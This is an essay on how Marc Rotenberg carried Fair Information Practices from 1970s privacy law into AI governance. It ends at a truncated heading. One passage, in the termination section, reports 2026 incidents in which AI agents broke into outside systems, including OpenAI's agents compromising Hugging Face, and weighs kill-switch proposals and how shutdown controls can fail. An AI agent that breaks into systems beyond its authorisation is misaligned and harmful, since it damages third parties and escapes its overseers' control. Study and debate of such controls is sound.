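# Marc Rotenberg's use of Fair Information Practices in AI governance

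## What Fair Information Practices are, and Rotenberg's part in their history

Marc Rotenberg is an American privacy lawyer who led the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, and later founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). He brought Fair Information Practices (FIPs), a set of rules from privacy law, into the debate over how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. FIPs give individuals rights over the records that organisations keep about them, and impose matching duties on those organisations.

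A US government committee wrote the first FIPs for the computers of the early 1970s. In his history *Fair Information Practices*, Robert Gellman (2025) finds that they still underlie many national privacy laws, and he dates the international agreement on them to the late 1970s.

### The 1973 report

The US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) ran or helped fund many of the computer systems that held files on Americans. Its secretary, Elliot Richardson, feared that such systems could damage privacy and due process, so he set up an advisory committee, which first met in the spring of 1972. The members included two state legislators, a union official and the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Most felt no great urgency at first but changed their minds as they heard testimony from more than 100 witnesses. HEW published the committee's findings in July 1973 in *Records, Computers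 and the Rights of Citizens*.

Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the Rand Corporation, signed the report as chairman, and later writers tend to credit him with FIPs. Gellman (2014) does so in the title of *Willis Ware's Lasting Contribution to Privacy*, and Rotenberg does so in *Fair AI Practices*, a 2022 essay in the magazine Communications of the ACM that compares the 1973 principles with a White House document on AI. But Ware took over partway through the committee's work. Frances Grommers, a physician who lectured at the Harvard School of Public Health, chaired the committee from May 1972 to January 1973.

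The members concluded that computers had made it much easier for records to affect people than for people to affect records. They worried more about easy searches and shared files, even when everyone involved meant well, than about outside intruders. They thought that good technical security could keep out most intruders, and that most leaks came from employees with proper access.

One of their examples was the National Driver Register, a federal list of people whose driving licences a state had denied or withdrawn. Before the Register existed, states checked with each other only about blatantly suspicious applicants. Once a search cost almost nothing, most states ran every application through the Register. The searches produced about 5,000 possible matches a day, which clerks narrowed to about 500 probable ones, and the operators estimated that three quarters of those were right. The other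 125 or so people a day might have to prove that they had not lost a licence. At least one state put the whole burden of proof on the applicant.

The HEW committee also looked at a health system on an Indian reservation in the Southwest. The system held records on about 14,000 people, and its managers used statistics to identify "high risk" groups. The committee warned against assuming that an individual will behave as the statistics predict for the group. It wrote that, in theory, people are sufficiently protected if they can learn of the label and contest it, but it doubted that someone acting alone could easily win the argument.

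Their answer to all this was a set of five principles. In plain words:

1. No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
2. A person must be able to find out what a record about them contains and how the organisation uses it.
3. A person must be able to stop an organisation from taking information it obtained for one purpose and using it for another without their consent.
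4. A person must be able to correct or amend a record about them.
5. An organisation that creates, keeps, uses or passes on personal records must make sure that the data are reliable for the intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

The committee based the list on an idea it called mutuality, which meant that the individual should have a right to take part in decisions about what goes into a record and what happens to it afterwards. Several writers of the time had defined privacy as the individual's right to decide alone what others may know. The members thought this a poor fit for records, because a record usually serves both the person and the organisation. They also objected to the existing practice, in which the organisation decided alone.

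This makes FIPs largely procedural. The committee admitted that its formula could not settle in advance which data an organisation may record, or why. An organisation could therefore follow all five principles and still run a system that should not have been built.

The committee dealt with that problem separately and less strictly. It urged administrators to ask, before they built or enlarged a system, what purposes it would serve, whether they could achieve those purposes without collecting the data, whether each item bore on a decision they actually had to make about a person, and whether the data had to be kept on a computer in identifiable form, and for how long. The members thought that careful answers might prevent some systems from being built or enlarged. But they offered the questions only as advice, and doubted that anyone could write firm criteria for when a system should exist.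 The binding requirement was that an organisation planning a new system would have to announce it early enough for people to comment.

The HEW committee was much tougher on enforcement. It asked Congress to turn the principles into a Code of Fair Information Practice covering all automated personal data systems, in business as well as government. Any breach would count as an "unfair information practice" and bring civil and criminal penalties. Courts could issue injunctions to prevent breaches. Individuals could sue, alone or as a class, for actual and punitive damages, and recover their lawyers' fees if they won.

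The committee considered a federal agency with power to license data systems but decided against it. Members thought it would be complicated and costly, might hold up useful applications, and could not attract enough public support. That left much of the enforcement to the courts and people willing to sue. This was a weakness because, as the committee's own account of the law shows, people often never discover that a record caused their trouble, and few can afford a lawsuit for moral satisfaction. The rules on notice and access partly addressed the first problem, and the provisions for damages and legal fees partly addressed the second.

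The committee also limited its subject in a way that matters a good deal for AI. In a footnote, it excluded computers that control traffic, run power systems and factories, or help doctors with diagnoses, reasoning that such systems typically need little identifiable information about people. FIPs began as rules about records, so they did not cover a machine that kept no records on anyone, even if it could do serious harm.

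### From the report into law

Congress passed the Privacy Act the following year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Act of 1974* describes the statute as a code of fair information practices for federal agencies. It closely resembles the 1973 principles, and Sarah Andrews (2001), who then worked at EPIC, matched the two provision by provision in *Protecting Privacy through Government Regulation*. Agencies must publish a notice of each system of records and, with some exceptions, get a person's written consent before disclosing a record. They may collect only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or presidential order. Individuals can see their records, seek changes, and sue for damages. Some violations carry a criminal penalty of $5,000.

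Congress kept much of the enforcement the committee had proposed, but it bound only federal agencies, while the committee had wanted one code for everybody. The United States never followed with a general federal privacy law. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles* (1997) explains that it instead passed separate statutes for particular sectors, such as credit reporting and video rental. EPIC's *The Privacy Act of 1974* points out that even within government, law enforcement agencies can exempt themselves from the Act's rules, and other agencies have used an exception for "routine use" to get around the limits on sharing.

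Rotenberg has written that the 1973 report led directly to the Act. This accurately describes the source of the Act's content but leaves out the politics. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974*, Congress wanted to curb the illegal surveillance that the Watergate scandal had exposed, and feared that agencies would use the Social Security number to combine files on citizens. The committee had shared the second fear. Watergate probably did more than any advisory report to get a bill passed so quickly.

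The next version came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its council adopted the OECD's *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) on 23 September 1980, partly to protect privacy and partly to keep data moving across borders. They contain eight principles:

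- Collection limitation: organisations should gather personal data within limits, by lawful and fair means and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent.
- Data quality: the data should be relevant to their purpose, accurate, complete and up to date.
- Purpose specification: the organisation should state its purposes no later than the time of collection.
- Use limitation: it should not use or disclose the data for other purposes, except with consent or by authority of law.
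- Security safeguards: it should protect the data against risks such as loss, unauthorised access and alteration.
- Openness: it should be open about its practices and policies, and people should be able to find out what data exist, what they are for and who controls them.
- Individual participation: a person should be able to obtain the data about them, challenge them, and have them corrected or erased if the challenge succeeds.
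- Accountability: whoever controls the data should answer for compliance with the other principles.

Most of the eight OECD principles restate the 1973 list in finer divisions. The main addition is collection limitation, since the American committee had largely left administrators to decide how much data to collect. Accountability also became a separate principle. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment without legal force, so member countries have to write their own laws. The OECD kept all eight principles unchanged when it revised the guidelines in 2013.

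A binding treaty followed within months. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* for signature on 28 January 1981. Lawyers usually call it Convention 108, after its number in the treaty series. Article 5 covers fair collection, purpose, relevance, accuracy and storage time. Article 8 lets people find out whether a file on them exists, obtain their data, and have the data corrected or erased if someone has processed them unlawfully. Article 10 requires each country to provide sanctions and remedies. The Convention also requires special safeguards for data on matters such as race, health, religion and politics, a category that appears in neither the five American principles nor the OECD's eight.

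The convention is binding on states. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) explains that individuals cannot derive rights from the treaty itself, only from the national laws that carry it out.

"Fair Information Practices" is best taken as the American name for rules that several countries arrived at together, with influence running in several directions. Andrews wrote that the international texts mirrored the American report, and people who work on US privacy law often say the same. But the Council of Europe's drafters said they started from two resolutions that the Council had adopted in 1973 and 1974, after a 1968 recommendation from its parliamentary assembly. The American committee had read official reports from Canada, Britain and Sweden. Andrews herself cites the political scientist Colin Bennett, who found that the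 United States and Sweden had reached similar rules independently. By the late 1970s, the OECD and the United States both had observers on the Council of Europe's committee.

### Rights, duties and three terms

All these texts give individuals rights and organisations duties, and the two depend on each other. A right to see a file is of little use if nobody has to disclose that the file exists, and people can't refuse new uses of their data until the organisation has said what the original use was. Some duties, such as security and accuracy, apply whether or not anyone complains, so people do not have to monitor every database that holds their name. The Council of Europe drafters wanted national law to back both the duties and the rights with sanctions and remedies.

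Rotenberg's later work on AI draws on three ideas from this framework, and each has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech.

Transparency mostly appears under other names, such as public notice in the 1973 report and openness in the OECD guidelines. It covers the existence of a system, its purposes, the person or body in charge and the individual's own data. The American committee wanted a yearly notice that also listed the sources of the data, every type of use and the procedure for contesting a record. None of the three texts gives people a general right to know how a decision was reached. A woman refused a benefit could learn that the agency had a file on her, read it and correct it, but still not know how the agency had used it to reach its decision.

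Accountability means that an identifiable party is responsible for following the rules. The HEW committee wanted each organisation to name one person responsible for each system, and it wanted the rules to be enforceable in court. In its guidelines, the OECD places the duty on the "data controller", the party that decides on the contents and use of the data, even if an agent does the processing. Since 2013 it has also asked controllers to be ready to show a regulator how they comply.

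Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation may not use data it obtained for one purpose for another without the person's consent or legal authority. The texts differ over what counts as another purpose. The American committee required explicit, informed consent for any use beyond the stated purpose as the individual would reasonably understand it. The OECD and the Council of Europe give organisations more room by allowing new uses that are not "incompatible" with the original ones, but the Council of Europe added that nobody should store data for undefined purposes.

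### Rotenberg's career

Rotenberg was thirteen when the 1973 principles came out, going by the birth date in the Wikipedia article *Marc Rotenberg*, and he played no part in them. According to his Georgetown Law faculty biography, he worked after law school as counsel to Senator Patrick Leahy on the Senate Judiciary Committee, co-founded EPIC and later founded CAIDP. He has taught information privacy law at Georgetown since 1990, served on the OECD's AI Group of Experts and helped draft the OECD AI Principles, according to the American Law Institute's *Marc Rotenberg*. The OECD's profile, *Marc Rotenberg*, lists him as a member of its Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy. The Georgetown and OECD pages give no dates for EPIC or CAIDP, but The Org's *Marc Rotenberg*, a third-party career profile, lists him as president of EPIC from 1994 to 2020 and of CAIDP from June 2020. On those dates, he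 was at EPIC when he published his law review defence of FIPs in 2001 and when he helped draft the Universal Guidelines for AI in 2018.

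## The 2001 article: privacy protected by law, not by software and markets

In 2001 Rotenberg published "Fair Information Practices and the Architecture of Privacy (What Larry Doesn't Get)" in the Stanford Technology Law Review. "Larry" is Lawrence Lessig, a law professor whose 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* was widely read among internet lawyers. Lessig wanted people to own their personal data and have software bargain over it for them. Rotenberg thought this approach ignored a legal tradition that already dealt with the problem, and he proposed FIPs as the better framework.

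### Lessig's proposal

Lessig argued that four things constrain what people do online: law, markets, social norms and "code", by which he meant the design of the technology itself. For example, designing browsers to send each website the address of the page a visitor has just left affects privacy much as a statute might. Lessig's slogan for this was "code is law", and Rotenberg predicted in his first footnote that law school bookstores would soon sell bumper stickers and T-shirts with the phrase.

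Schwartz (2000), in *Beyond Lessig's Code for Internet Privacy*, describes two harms that worried Lessig. The first is that a company that profiles its customers keeps offering them more of what they chose before, which gradually presses them into a pattern. The second is that cheap data lets companies sort customers into ranks, as frequent flier programmes do, which Lessig thought would bring back distinctions that Americans had rejected in the eighteenth century. He did not expect published privacy policies to help much, because nobody has the time or patience to read them.

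Lessig's remedy had two parts. The law would give each person a property right in their own data, so a company would need their agreement and might have to offer something in return. Software would then negotiate for them, since nobody could do so by hand with every website. Lessig imagined an "electronic butler" inside the browser. The user would state once what data they would give up and on what terms, and the browser would then negotiate with each site in a fraction of a second. Without an agreement, the site would get no data.

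Lessig wrote that the software would need "the push of law", and in May 2000 he urged Congress to subsidise it or make it compulsory. He and Rotenberg therefore differed mainly over the kind of law they wanted. Lessig wanted a right that people could trade, while Rotenberg wanted FIPs, which impose duties on whoever holds the data. *Programmed Privacy Promises* (McGeveran, 2001) reports that others wanted much less government involvement. A 1999 survey in the Harvard Law Review predicted that the software would produce the best level of privacy without any new legal right.

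### How P3P worked

The software was the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard developed by the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's technical standards body. Cranor (2002) traces it to the autumn of 1996, when the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, began gathering industry support for the idea. AT&T, IBM, America Online and Microsoft joined the early talks, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. By McGeveran's count, at least 22 of the 35 members of the group that wrote the final specification came from companies.

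He describes a process that went roughly like this:

1. The website translates its privacy policy into a standard code. For each item of data it states the purpose, choosing from twelve that range from completing the current order to telemarketing, and the kinds of recipient. It also states how long it keeps the data and whether people can see what it holds on them.
2. The user tells their own software, the "user agent", which data they will give, to whom and for what. They might release a postal address for deliveries but not for mailing lists.
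3. On each visit, the user agent fetches the site's coded policy first.
4. It compares the policy with the user's preferences. If the two match, the page loads and the user notices nothing.
5. If they conflict, the user agent shows a warning and may block the page. The user can leave, or override their preferences and go in.

Lessig's butler would have negotiated at the last step, but P3P's designers had dropped a feature for offers and counteroffers, so a visitor could only accept the site's terms or leave. P3P also couldn't check whether a site followed its own policy. The privacy expert Larry Ponemon estimated at the time that 80 per cent of companies broke their own privacy policies, usually through carelessness.

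Microsoft's version of P3P, built into Internet Explorer 6 in 2001, was weaker still. It covered only cookies, the small files that sites store on a visitor's computer. By default, the browser accepted a cookie if the site offered a way to opt out.

P3P also required much less of a site than FIPs would. A site had to state whether people could see their data and how long it would keep the data, but "none" was a valid answer to the first and "indefinitely" to the second. A site could comply fully with the standard and still refuse the access and correction that the 1973 principles require.

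### Rotenberg's case

McGeveran was a student at New York University when he replied to Rotenberg, and his citations outline the 2001 article. The article is partly legal history, and Andrews, then Rotenberg's colleague at EPIC, cites it for the phrase "American Tort", meaning the right to sue over an invasion of privacy.

In her own account, from the same year, she explains why that right was not enough. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that new inventions and business methods called for a legal "right to be let alone". By 1960 more than 300 privacy cases had reached the appeal courts. The resulting law covers intrusion, the use of someone's name or likeness, publicity about private life, and publicity that shows a person in a false light. It does little about a company that quietly collects and sells accurate facts, so governments turned to statutes based on FIPs.

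Rotenberg traced the growth of FIPs and attacked Lessig for leaving this tradition out. He had long seen privacy as a matter for public rules. His page at EPIC includes a 1996 prediction that privacy would matter to the information economy as consumer protection and the environment had mattered to industrial society. In both fields, the law sets minimum standards for everyone instead of leaving each customer or resident to negotiate their own.

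Rotenberg praised anonymity and encryption in the article, but he reserved the term "privacy-enhancing technology" for tools that by their nature limit the collection of personal data. A service that strips identifying details from web traffic qualifies, but P3P does not, because it deals with the terms on which sites collect data and need not reduce the amount. McGeveran answered that P3P gives people more control over their data, and that this control is what data privacy means. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects which tools count as successful. A tool whose users all end up handing over more data can still succeed by McGeveran's test, but not by Rotenberg's.

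In paragraphs 72 to 89, Rotenberg criticises P3P directly and concludes that its code "maps nicely to the anti-regulatory views espoused by industry". *Pretty Poor Privacy* (2000), a joint report by EPIC and the privacy company Junkbusters, had made a similar case. It found little evidence that P3P would improve privacy, according to a summary by the news site LinuxSecurity, and recommended standards built on FIPs and tools that minimise or eliminate the collection of identifying data. Salon (2000) reported that both organisations called P3P a Trojan horse because they believed the Clinton administration and companies such as Microsoft would use it as an excuse to delay legislation.

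They had good reason for the suspicion. The World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures*, a history of privacy self-regulation, concludes that industry backed P3P partly to avoid legislation. In 2001 computer industry lobbyists were openly arguing that P3P made web privacy laws unnecessary. Still, we can't judge what the same tool could do under stricter laws from its sponsors' motives.

Lessig had named Rotenberg among advocates who treat privacy as an inalienable right and would make it a crime to sell one's data. Rotenberg rejected this description in a footnote, and McGeveran agrees that it was inaccurate. FIPs allow people to consent to new uses of their data. If data were property, a site that bought a visitor's browsing history could resell it to a marketing firm, because sellers normally lose any say over what they have sold. Under FIPs, the organisation that receives the data must still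 keep them secure, let the person see and correct them, and get consent or legal authority before using them for something else.

 

On this point, Rotenberg's argument was stronger than Lessig's. McGeveran, who liked markets more than Rotenberg did, gave up on property rights in data for much the same reason.

### Could law and P3P work together?

McGeveran called the choice between P3P and regulation a false dichotomy. He wanted the law to treat a site's P3P policy as a binding promise, and he proposed several rules to make the promise worth having.

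Lawmakers could require sites to post P3P policies, or ban them from collecting data without explicit agreement, which P3P would let them obtain easily. They could also bar sites from applying a new policy to data they already held. This was a current problem, because eBay had recently switched the preferences of at least six million members who had opted out of marketing messages. Lawmakers could let people sue for a fixed sum, since misuse of data seldom causes a loss that a court can measure, and have a regulator such as the FTC take on cases too expensive for individuals. They could also require strict default settings in user agents, so that people who never changed them stayed protected.

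McGeveran's scheme is a good answer to the view that P3P could only serve the opponents of regulation. Even Simson Garfinkel, the Salon writer who agreed with EPIC about the politics, thought that P3P could be impressive in combination with regulation. But legal rules provide most of the protection in McGeveran's scheme, as he more or less says. A system of promises also protects only what a site has promised unless lawmakers add minimum standards, and with those standards it looks a lot like FIPs with a better form of notice.

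Congress required federal agencies to use P3P or something similar, but it never passed the kind of general law McGeveran wanted. In *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, Cranor (2013) looked back on P3P, whose final working group she had chaired. As her title indicates, she partly agreed with Rotenberg, finding tools like P3P insufficient to protect privacy but still necessary.

### Postrel's defence of market choice

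Postrel's *The Politics of Privacy* (1998) responded to testimony Rotenberg gave to a House subcommittee three years before his article. He had said that self-regulation had failed to protect privacy online and had made it harder to reach a coherent policy. Postrel imagined a fifth grader who sells Girl Scout cookies through her own website and emails a friend that a boy in their class has ordered six boxes. If sharing a fact about someone always requires their consent, the girl has violated the boy's privacy.

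Postrel argued that both sides of a transaction own the facts about it, and that a consent rule would restrict ordinary speech and in effect outlaw reputation. She preferred to let sites set their own practices and visitors decide whether to stay. Small sites could then grow without complex systems for managing visitors' information.

Postrel's point about ownership counts more against Lessig than against Rotenberg, because FIPs do not depend on people owning the facts about themselves. The 1973 committee started from an observation close to hers, that a record usually serves both the person and the organisation.

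The free speech objection is harder to answer, and American courts had not settled it. In 1999 a federal appeals court struck down rules on handling personal data for violating the First Amendment, while in 2001 another upheld limits on selling credit-report data for marketing. McGeveran's scheme largely avoids the problem, because a company that promises not to pass on data gives up whatever right it had to do so. That argument doesn't apply to a statute that imposes purpose limitation on every company.

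As for choice, McGeveran cites a survey in which 90 per cent of consumers would give an email address in exchange for personalised content, but only 18 per cent would if the site shared the address with others. Postrel was right that many people are happy to trade their data, but their agreement also seems to depend on what happens to the data next, which is the concern behind purpose limitation.

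### Cate and notice and choice

Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, testified at the same U.S. Senate hearing as Rotenberg during the 107th Congress (2001 to early 2003). In *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, a book chapter he submitted to the FTC, Cate (2009) argued that FIPs had proved inadequate, at least in the form regulators had given them, known as notice and choice. Under notice and choice, a company publishes a privacy policy and the user accepts it or goes elsewhere.

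Notice and choice keeps the openness of the original principles and a weak form of consent, but it drops limits on collection, the duty to keep data accurate, and the individual's right to see and correct a record. P3P automated much the same approach, so Cate's complaint overlaps with Rotenberg's.

The charge therefore mostly does not apply to the full set of principles that Rotenberg defended. The United States never required business as a whole to follow that set, so the failure of American privacy notices is weak evidence against it. The Cato Institute's *Consumer Online Privacy* goes further than Cate and blames FIPs themselves, arguing that they were too complex and inconsistent to be widely adopted. That is hard to reconcile with Europe, where Andrews lists seventeen countries with comprehensive data protection laws by the early 1990s, though passing a law does not prove that it works.

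Cate's criticism does apply to purpose limitation. The rule allows new uses of data with the person's consent, and if consent means clicking past a document nobody reads, the rule protects very little. The drafters of FIPs had included this exception, and regulators were widening it. Schwartz, who also preferred FIPs to Lessig's plan, proposed a partial remedy. He wanted rules that nobody could waive wherever bargaining was likely to fail, and elsewhere a default that kept data private unless the person opted in.

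EPIC kept to the full set of FIPs. While Rotenberg was still its president, EPIC (2019) asked Congress for a baseline federal law to enforce FIPs and a data protection agency to safeguard Americans' privacy.

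## The Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, compared with the privacy principles

While defending FIPs as the basis for privacy law, EPIC was also working on AI. It began a campaign for "algorithmic transparency" in 2014. After a closed White House meeting on AI in May 2018, EPIC joined scientific societies and nearly 100 experts in petitioning the government to let the public comment on its AI policy. That autumn Rotenberg and others set out the Universal Guidelines for AI (the Guidelines), twelve principles they thought such a policy should contain.

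### Drafting and release

Rotenberg asked several groups, including EPIC's advisory board, to comment on a one-page draft, according to a post on EPIC's blog. A version dated 9 October 2018 included an invitation to comment through the Public Voice, a project EPIC set up in the 1990s to bring civil society groups into decisions about the internet.

Eight days later CSISAC, the council that represents civil society groups at the OECD, asked its members to sign the guidelines. Its call for signatures, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), cited *The Madrid Privacy Declaration* (2009) as the project's main reference document. In that declaration, more than 100 civil society groups and privacy experts had reaffirmed their support for a global framework of FIPs. They also supported privacy-enhancing techniques, in roughly the narrow sense that Rotenberg had defended in 2001.

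The Public Voice released the final text, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), in Brussels on 23 October, at a civil society event alongside the annual conference of the world's data protection commissioners. EPIC's *ICDPPC 2018 Conference Highlights* (2018) puts attendance at the conference at more than 1,500. The programme for the civil society event, The Public Voice's *AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights* (2018), lists Rotenberg as moderator of a panel on law and ethics.

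More than 150 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations from 30 countries had signed by then, according to EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018). The signatories included the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the former chess champion Garry Kasparov. Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, endorsed the text at the event. Anyone could sign online, and the list of 2018 signatories in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) includes an organisation from Fiji called "Nn3rBi4GwJMRk", so the numbers should be read with a little caution.

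Rotenberg's OECD profile credits him with helping to draft the Guidelines, and the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018) credits him with proposing them. He seems to have started the project and run the consultation, but these accounts do not establish who wrote each principle.

### What the drafters took from FIPs

According to the explanatory memorandum that The Public Voice published with the Guidelines, they address the obligations of "institutions" and the rights of "individuals", and this "follows from the articulation of fair information practices in the data protection field". The Guidelines use "institution" rather than the more familiar "organization" to stress that the obligations are permanent.

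That sentence is about the structure of the Guidelines. The drafters claimed a weaker link between the content and the privacy principles, since they also drew on human rights doctrine and ethical guidelines and described some of the principles as new. Their reference list includes the Privacy Act, the OECD privacy guidelines and Convention 108. It omits the 1973 report but includes a 1976 book by Joseph Weizenbaum, who had sat on the committee that wrote the report.

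The table compares each principle with the 1973 list and the OECD's eight principles. The labels come from comparing the texts, except where the discussion below attributes them to the drafters.

| Principle | What it requires | Relation to FIPs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | People can learn the basis of an AI decision about them, including the factors, logic and techniques | Adapted: FIPs open up the record and its uses, but not the reasoning |
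| 2. Human determination | A person makes the final determination | New |
| 3. Identification | The public can find out which institution is responsible for a system | Inherited from openness |
| 4. Fairness | Systems must not reflect unfair bias or make impermissible discriminatory decisions | New |
| 5. Assessment and accountability | Institutions evaluate a system's purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it, and answer for its decisions | Adapted: accountability is old, but assessment was only advice in 1973 |
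| 6. Accuracy, reliability and validity | Institutions ensure all three for decisions | Adapted: FIPs require reliable data |
| 7. Data quality | Institutions establish where input data came from and ensure their quality and relevance | Inherited |
| 8. Public safety | Institutions assess and control the risks of systems that direct physical devices | New |
| 9. Cybersecurity | Institutions secure AI systems against threats | Adapted: FIPs protect the data |
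| 10. No secret profiling | No institution may run a secret profiling system | Inherited from the first 1973 principle |
| 11. No unitary scoring | No national government may keep a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents | New |
| 12. Termination | An institution must shut down a system if human control is no longer possible | New |

FIPs apply when an organisation keeps a record about someone, while the Guidelines mostly apply when a system makes a decision about someone. Most of the adaptations follow from this difference. A decision can be wrong or unjust even when every record behind it is correct, so the drafters needed duties that apply to the outcome.

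The drafters traced the transparency principle to the Privacy Act, European data protection law and Convention 108. This overstates its resemblance to the Privacy Act, which gives people access to their files but not to the reasoning behind decisions. Three days after the guidelines were released, Rotenberg and two colleagues sent the US National Science Foundation EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), which also cited the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. That Act is probably a closer precedent, because the principle rests on a person's right to know the basis of an adverse decision. The drafters accepted that people might not be able to interpret a particular decision, but they still wanted institutions to make an explanation possible.

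Human determination has no counterpart in the 1973 list or the OECD's eight principles, though it was not new to data protection law. The commissioners' *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (ICDPPC, 2018) refers to an existing right, in some places, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. The Guidelines state the right without exceptions, but the memorandum weakens it considerably. A person cannot approve every move of a self-driving car in advance, so the drafters asked for a human assessment of the outcome "where an automated system fails", which leaves open who decides whether the system has failed.

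### Fairness, and Dwork's objection

In FIPs, "fair" describes how an organisation handles records, whereas the Guidelines use it to judge results. EPIC's comments cite an Amazon recruitment tool that favoured men because the company had trained it on data about past successful employees, who were mostly men. Correcting individual records would not have helped the women the tool marked down.

Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist and EPIC adviser, raised a problem with this principle in a discussion with EPIC's staff. She asked what it means to tell an algorithm's designers to be fair when "there is no source of ground truth". Rotenberg suggested that this might be a reason to leave such decisions to people instead of AI. Dwork replied that AI systems were little worse than human decision-makers, and that something could be useful without being perfect.

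She had a good point about the wording. The October draft told institutions to ensure that systems "do not reflect bias". The final version changed this to "unfair bias", and the drafters conceded in the memorandum that every automated system reflects some bias and that there is no simple answer to what makes it unfair. An institution therefore can't tell whether it complies with the principle. But legislators often write open standards and leave courts and regulators to work them out case by case, so the vagueness is a reason to add more detailed rules under the principle rather than to drop it. Rotenberg's reply is less convincing, because a human decision-maker has no ground truth for fairness either.

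Dwork also doubted that transparency would solve the problem. She supported making code available, but thought it more useful to test a system and ask why two similar people get different results when one minor factor, such as region, changes. The Guidelines partly address this concern by including a right of access to the factors and logic behind a decision, as well as the techniques.

### Public safety and termination

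The public safety principle reverses the HEW committee's decision to leave out computers that control traffic, power systems and factories. The Guidelines cover systems that control physical devices because such systems can hurt people, whether or not they hold a file on anyone.

Termination goes even further beyond the FIPs, which govern how an organisation runs a system of records but do not require it to switch the system off. The drafters called termination "the ultimate statement of accountability". In the comments to the National Science Foundation, EPIC extended the duty to hiring and pay systems that an assessment had found unfair, invalid or discriminatory, although the principle itself mentions only the loss of human control.

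In 2026 American politicians took up a related idea after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Two members of the House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, a similar bill failed on the Senate floor in September, and California's governor ordered officials to draw up safety recommendations that include a kill switch. All three proposals would require developers to maintain a way to slow or stop their systems, and let government agencies order its use in an emergency. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* sets out the case against them:

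- Hackers would target the shutdown mechanism, and someone might send a false order.
- The developer of an open-weight model, which others can download and run themselves, may have no means of stopping it.
- Revoking an agent's credentials or cutting its network access may work better than shutting down the model.
- Shutdown does not repair the damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, OpenAI still had to revoke credentials and rebuild compromised infrastructure.

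The Center was arguing against government powers, whereas the Guidelines put the duty on the institution and give no official the power to shut a system down. The points about hackers and false orders are therefore much weaker here. The one about open-weight models does apply, because an institution can't terminate copies that it does not run. The duty also begins only when human control is no longer possible, by which point the institution may be unable to carry it out. To be useful, the principle needs a further duty to build and test the means of shutdown beforehand. The public safety principle, which requires "safety controls", could supply that duty for machines in the physical world, but it might not cover software agents.

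### What happened to purpose limitation

None of the twelve principles limits the purposes for which an institution may use personal data, although the draft that The Public Voice circulated on 9 October did. The draft's data quality principle had a second sentence that barred institutions from secondary uses of "data collected for AI processing" beyond the original purpose of collection. That sentence was gone two weeks later, and the memorandum contains no explanation for its removal.

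The lost sentence was stricter than the rule in FIPs, since it made no exception for consent or legal authority. Read literally, it was also narrower, because it covered only data that an institution had collected for AI processing. It would not have stopped a company from training a model on payroll records or old photographs.

The drafters added the assessment duty in the same two weeks. The draft had said only that institutions must be responsible for an AI system's decisions. The final version requires them to evaluate the system's "purpose and objectives" before deployment, and the drafters explained that a central aim was to decide whether the system should exist. If the assessment reveals substantial risks, the project should stop. This turns the 1973 committee's advice to administrators into an obligation.

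But the purpose is that of the system. A hospital that assessed a tool for predicting missed appointments could build it from data patients had given for their treatment, and the principle would not clearly forbid this. The institution also carries out the assessment itself, and individuals have no right to object to the result.

The ban on unitary scoring addresses an extreme case of data reuse, in which a government combines data from many parts of a person's life into one number and then uses that number everywhere. The drafters compared it with universal identifiers, which data protection law often restricts, and thought a universal score was worse because it carries "a predetermined outcome" from one area of life to the next. This ban also became narrower, since the draft covered any national government score on citizens or residents, which might have included an ordinary tax-risk rating,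 while the final version covers only a "general-purpose" score.

The ban on unitary scores does not cover private companies. The drafters saw some risk of such scores in business but thought that competition and regulation might restrain them. This view of markets is surprisingly hopeful for a group led by Rotenberg, who had argued for years that competition would not protect privacy. A government could also reuse the same data for twenty separate scores without violating the ban.

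The commissioners showed that a text about AI could keep purpose limitation. Under their declaration, issued in the same city on the same day, organisations should use data in ways "not incompatible with the original purpose of their collection", and people have rights to information, access, objection and erasure. Buttarelli's office was one of its three authors, so he supported both texts and may well have seen the Guidelines as an addition to privacy law. That reading makes sense in Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had taken effect a few months earlier. It is less reassuring in the United States, which had no general privacy law for the Guidelines to add to.

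Other familiar parts of FIPs are missing or altered too:

- **Consent** does not appear. This has an advantage, given Cate's criticism of notice and choice, because an institution cannot escape the duties by getting people to click "accept".
- **Collection limitation** is also absent. Institutions must ensure that data are relevant, but relevance is a weak limit when almost any fact might improve a prediction.
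- **Access** now means access to the basis of a decision. In its comments, EPIC read the principle as covering the data and the "human agents" involved as well, neither of which the text mentions. The draft had banned keeping "a secret profile on an individual", but the final version bans secret profiling systems, so a company that admits to profiling people might still refuse to show them their profiles until it makes a decision about them.
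- **Correction** has no principle of its own. Institutions must ensure accuracy, and a person who gets a human determination can presumably point out mistakes, but nobody has an explicit right to amend a record.

### A refused flat

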